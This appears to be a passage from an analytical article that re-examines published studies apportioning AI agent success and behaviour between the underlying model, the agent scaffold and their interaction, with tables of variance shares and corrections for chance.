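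Part of NullClaw's effect is unrelated to unclear instructions, since its agents asked questions roughly 6 percentage points more often than agents in the other scaffolds even when the instructions were complete. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured how much each configuration's question rate rose when information was unclear. By this measure, the standard deviation was 5.0 points for scaffolds and 2.6 for models, a smaller gap than for the question rates themselves. They compared whole scaffolds, so the experiment does not identify which part of NullClaw encourages questions.

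The choice of models can matter just as much. In its main experiment, *MedicalHarness* crossed five openly available models with five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with three repeats. It compares the average variance between scaffolds when the model is fixed with the average variance between models when the scaffold is fixed:

$$\frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_M + SS_{MH}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means changing the scaffold makes more difference than changing the model. On questions about long patient histories, the ratio was 0.64 with all five models but 1.45 with the three in the main results. For those three, model averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and scaffold averages from 0.51 to 0.81. One of the other two models, Nemotron, was much less sensitive to the scaffold. Its scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.71, compared with 0.36 to 0.80 for GPT-OSS-120B. The paper also cites a ratio of 7.8 from an earlier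 comparison of three leading models in three configurations of one scaffold, and concludes that the ratio depends on the models, scaffolds and tasks.

### Success and behaviour have different shares

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model mattered more for success than for asking, even though both were measured in the same runs. The shares below come from their published rates, averaged over the six unclear versions.

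**Shares of the variation between the same 20 configurations (%)**

| Outcome | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for clarification | 12.5 | 46.4 | 41.1 |
| Completing the task within its constraints | 42.4 | 11.9 | 45.7 |

A variance share for task success is therefore poor evidence about a behavioural tendency. This matters for the best-known figures, the 41.4% and 1.5% from Ríos-García and colleagues, which describe success on scientific tasks over more than 25,000 runs. (The 64% and 10% that Ma and colleagues reported concern something else again, the relationship between a run's length and its success.)

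The 41.4% is credited to reasoning ability alone, not to the model as a whole. Ríos-García and colleagues first gave each model exam-like questions in each scientific field and used item response theory to estimate its knowledge and its reasoning ability. They then predicted task success from these abilities, the scaffold, the task and its difficulty. Knowledge and reasoning together received 45.2%. With only three models, the ability scores also stand in for anything else that makes one model more successful than another, so the 41.4% is weak evidence that reasoning is the cause.

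The researchers also claim, based on annotated records of runs, that the model is the main determinant of behaviour. The agent ignored evidence it had gathered in 68% of these records, and revised a belief after a test refuted it in only 26%. But the records all came from one scaffold, ReAct, chosen because its records contain explicit reasoning, so they can show how agents behave in ReAct but not how much the scaffold matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, assigned the labels. It agreed with human experts in 95.7% of cases in a sample of 25 records, which is reassuring, but this is an overall figure, and the model could still judge its own writing differently.

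Two experts also labelled 773 records by hand. These records come from only two models, but they do cover both ReAct and the other scaffold, structured tool calling, in which the model requests tools in a fixed format instead of ordinary text. Ríos-García and colleagues report that the model made more difference than the scaffold for most kinds of label. Their published counts show how much this varies with the behaviour. The table gives these counts as rates per 100 labels because the number of labels differs between configurations.

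**Expert labels per 100, and the shares calculated from them**

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, tool calling | GPT-4o, ReAct | GPT-4o, tool calling | Model share | Scaffold share | Interaction share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States its reasoning | 11.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| States a plan | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
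| Tries to validate a result | 12.5 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 1% | 27% | 72% |

Claude explains its reasoning more than GPT-4o in both scaffolds, so it is fair to credit a large share of that behaviour to the model. For plans and validation, moving from ReAct to tool calling lowered Claude's rate and raised GPT-4o's. Which model appears to check its work more often therefore depends on the scaffold.

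These shares are rough because each is calculated from four rates, with no allowance for chance or for differences in the tasks behind each rate. ReAct also has the model write out its thoughts, so Claude may have planned as much in the other scaffold without writing the plans out. Still, the counts do not support a general claim that the model determines behaviour.

A share calculated for accuracy can also hide a difference in behaviour. On two kinds of task in *MedicalHarness*, the percentage of runs that ended with any answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that every scaffold answered, accuracy differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons. Most of the scaffold's apparent effect on accuracy there comes from whether the agent delivers an answer at all. The one-hour limit explains some of this, because the gap in answer rates on clinical calculations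 narrowed as agents had more time.

### Where the interaction goes

The prediction equation that Ríos-García and colleagues chose has no interaction between model and scaffold. In it, the scaffold has the same effect for every model and task, but the effects of a model's knowledge and reasoning can differ across 16 combinations of field and difficulty. The model can therefore be credited with a lead that is larger on some tasks than on others, but the scaffold can't be credited with suiting a particular model.

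The researchers acknowledge that there is more than one way to calculate the split, and they compared eight versions of the equation. In every version, the scaffold and two minor factors together received less than 4%, which makes the scaffold's small main effect credible. But the published scores contain a large interaction between model and scaffold, which none of the eight versions included.

**Average task score over 17 combinations of field and difficulty**

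| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

GPT-OSS-120B does much worse than GPT-4o in ReAct but better than it in tool calling. When building surfaces for catalysis research, GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded in ReAct and always succeeded in tool calling. The sum-of-squares calculation for these six averages attributes 77% of the variation to the model, 5% to the scaffold and 18% to the interaction. The model still matters most in this set, but the choice of scaffold matters considerably to someone who uses GPT-OSS-120B.

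The interaction may come largely from simple formatting errors. About 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's records contained malformed replies, compared with 0.5% of Claude's, and the researchers did not repair them. Typical faults were invalid tool requests and, in ReAct, missing closing tags. A parser that accepted minor errors might remove much of the interaction and much of the scaffold's importance for this model.

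Estimates of the interaction can also be too high, because chance variation adds to them. In *MedicalHarness*, the average shares over four kinds of task were 57.5% for the model, 12.4% for the scaffold, 11.9% for the interaction and 18.2% for variation between repeats. The interaction between five models and five scaffolds has 4 × 4 = 16 degrees of freedom, the number of its values that can vary independently. The variation between three repeats of 25 configurations has 25 × 2 = 50. If models and scaffolds did not interact, the interaction's expected share from chance alone would be 16/50 of the repeats' share, or about 5.8%.

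On tasks where success was rare, such as screening patients for clinical trials, differences between repeated runs accounted for 39.8% of the variation. Chance alone would therefore give the interaction between model and scaffold a share of about 12.7%. The reported share is 14.1%, so there is little sign of a real interaction on those tasks. Applying the same correction to the averages leaves about 11% for the scaffold and 6% for the interaction. Together they account for about 17% of the variation, compared with about a quarter in the paper's summary.

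### Ranges and squares

Shi, Lin and colleagues found in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) that the choice of model affected benchmark scores 5.2 times as much as the choice of scaffold. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and estimated one effect for each model and one for each scaffold, adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark. The best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.087.

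This is roughly as lopsided as 41.4% against 1.5%, although it looks much less so. Variance shares use squared effects, and 5.2 squared is about 27, while the ratio of 41.4% to 1.5% is about 28. Agreement this close is a coincidence.

A range also tends to grow with the number of things compared. If model effects and scaffold effects came from the same normal distribution, the range across eight models would on average be about 1.4 times the range across four scaffolds. Shi and colleagues chose models of different abilities, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which made a wide range of scores almost certain. A study of eight leading models with the same scaffolds would probably have found a smaller ratio.

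Their design is also only a partial crossing. Each model ran in its own developer's scaffold and in Terminus-2, which none of the model developers made, so Claude Code ran only Claude models and Codex ran only GPT models. Claude Code and Codex can be compared through Terminus-2, but only by assuming that each would have the same effect on the other developer's models. The statistical model includes no interaction between model and scaffold, so the 5.2 cannot show whether any model depends heavily on its own developer's scaffold.

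When the researchers read the records of individual runs, they found that GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex. They attribute some of the differences between scaffolds to the order of work, since Terminus-2 has the agent plan, execute and finish, while Codex and Claude Code let it keep revising. They give no rate of giving up for each configuration, so nobody can yet say how much of GPT-5.4's tendency to give up would persist in a third scaffold.

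Adjusting for benchmark difficulty also affects the figures. Differences between benchmarks accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in scores. If Shi and colleagues had reported the model's share of all the variation, it would have been at most about a quarter, even though the gap between the best and worst models would have been the same. Their ratio avoids this problem because the same adjustment applies to models and scaffolds.

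Readers can recalculate a published share for their own circumstances only if the study also gives the rate for every configuration, as Huang and colleagues do. They can then drop the scaffolds they would never use and weight the rest by how often they use them. A team deciding whether to move DeepSeek V4 Pro from OpenClaw to NullClaw doesn't need a share, because the table shows that the rate of questions rose from 3.0% to 47.3% with that change.
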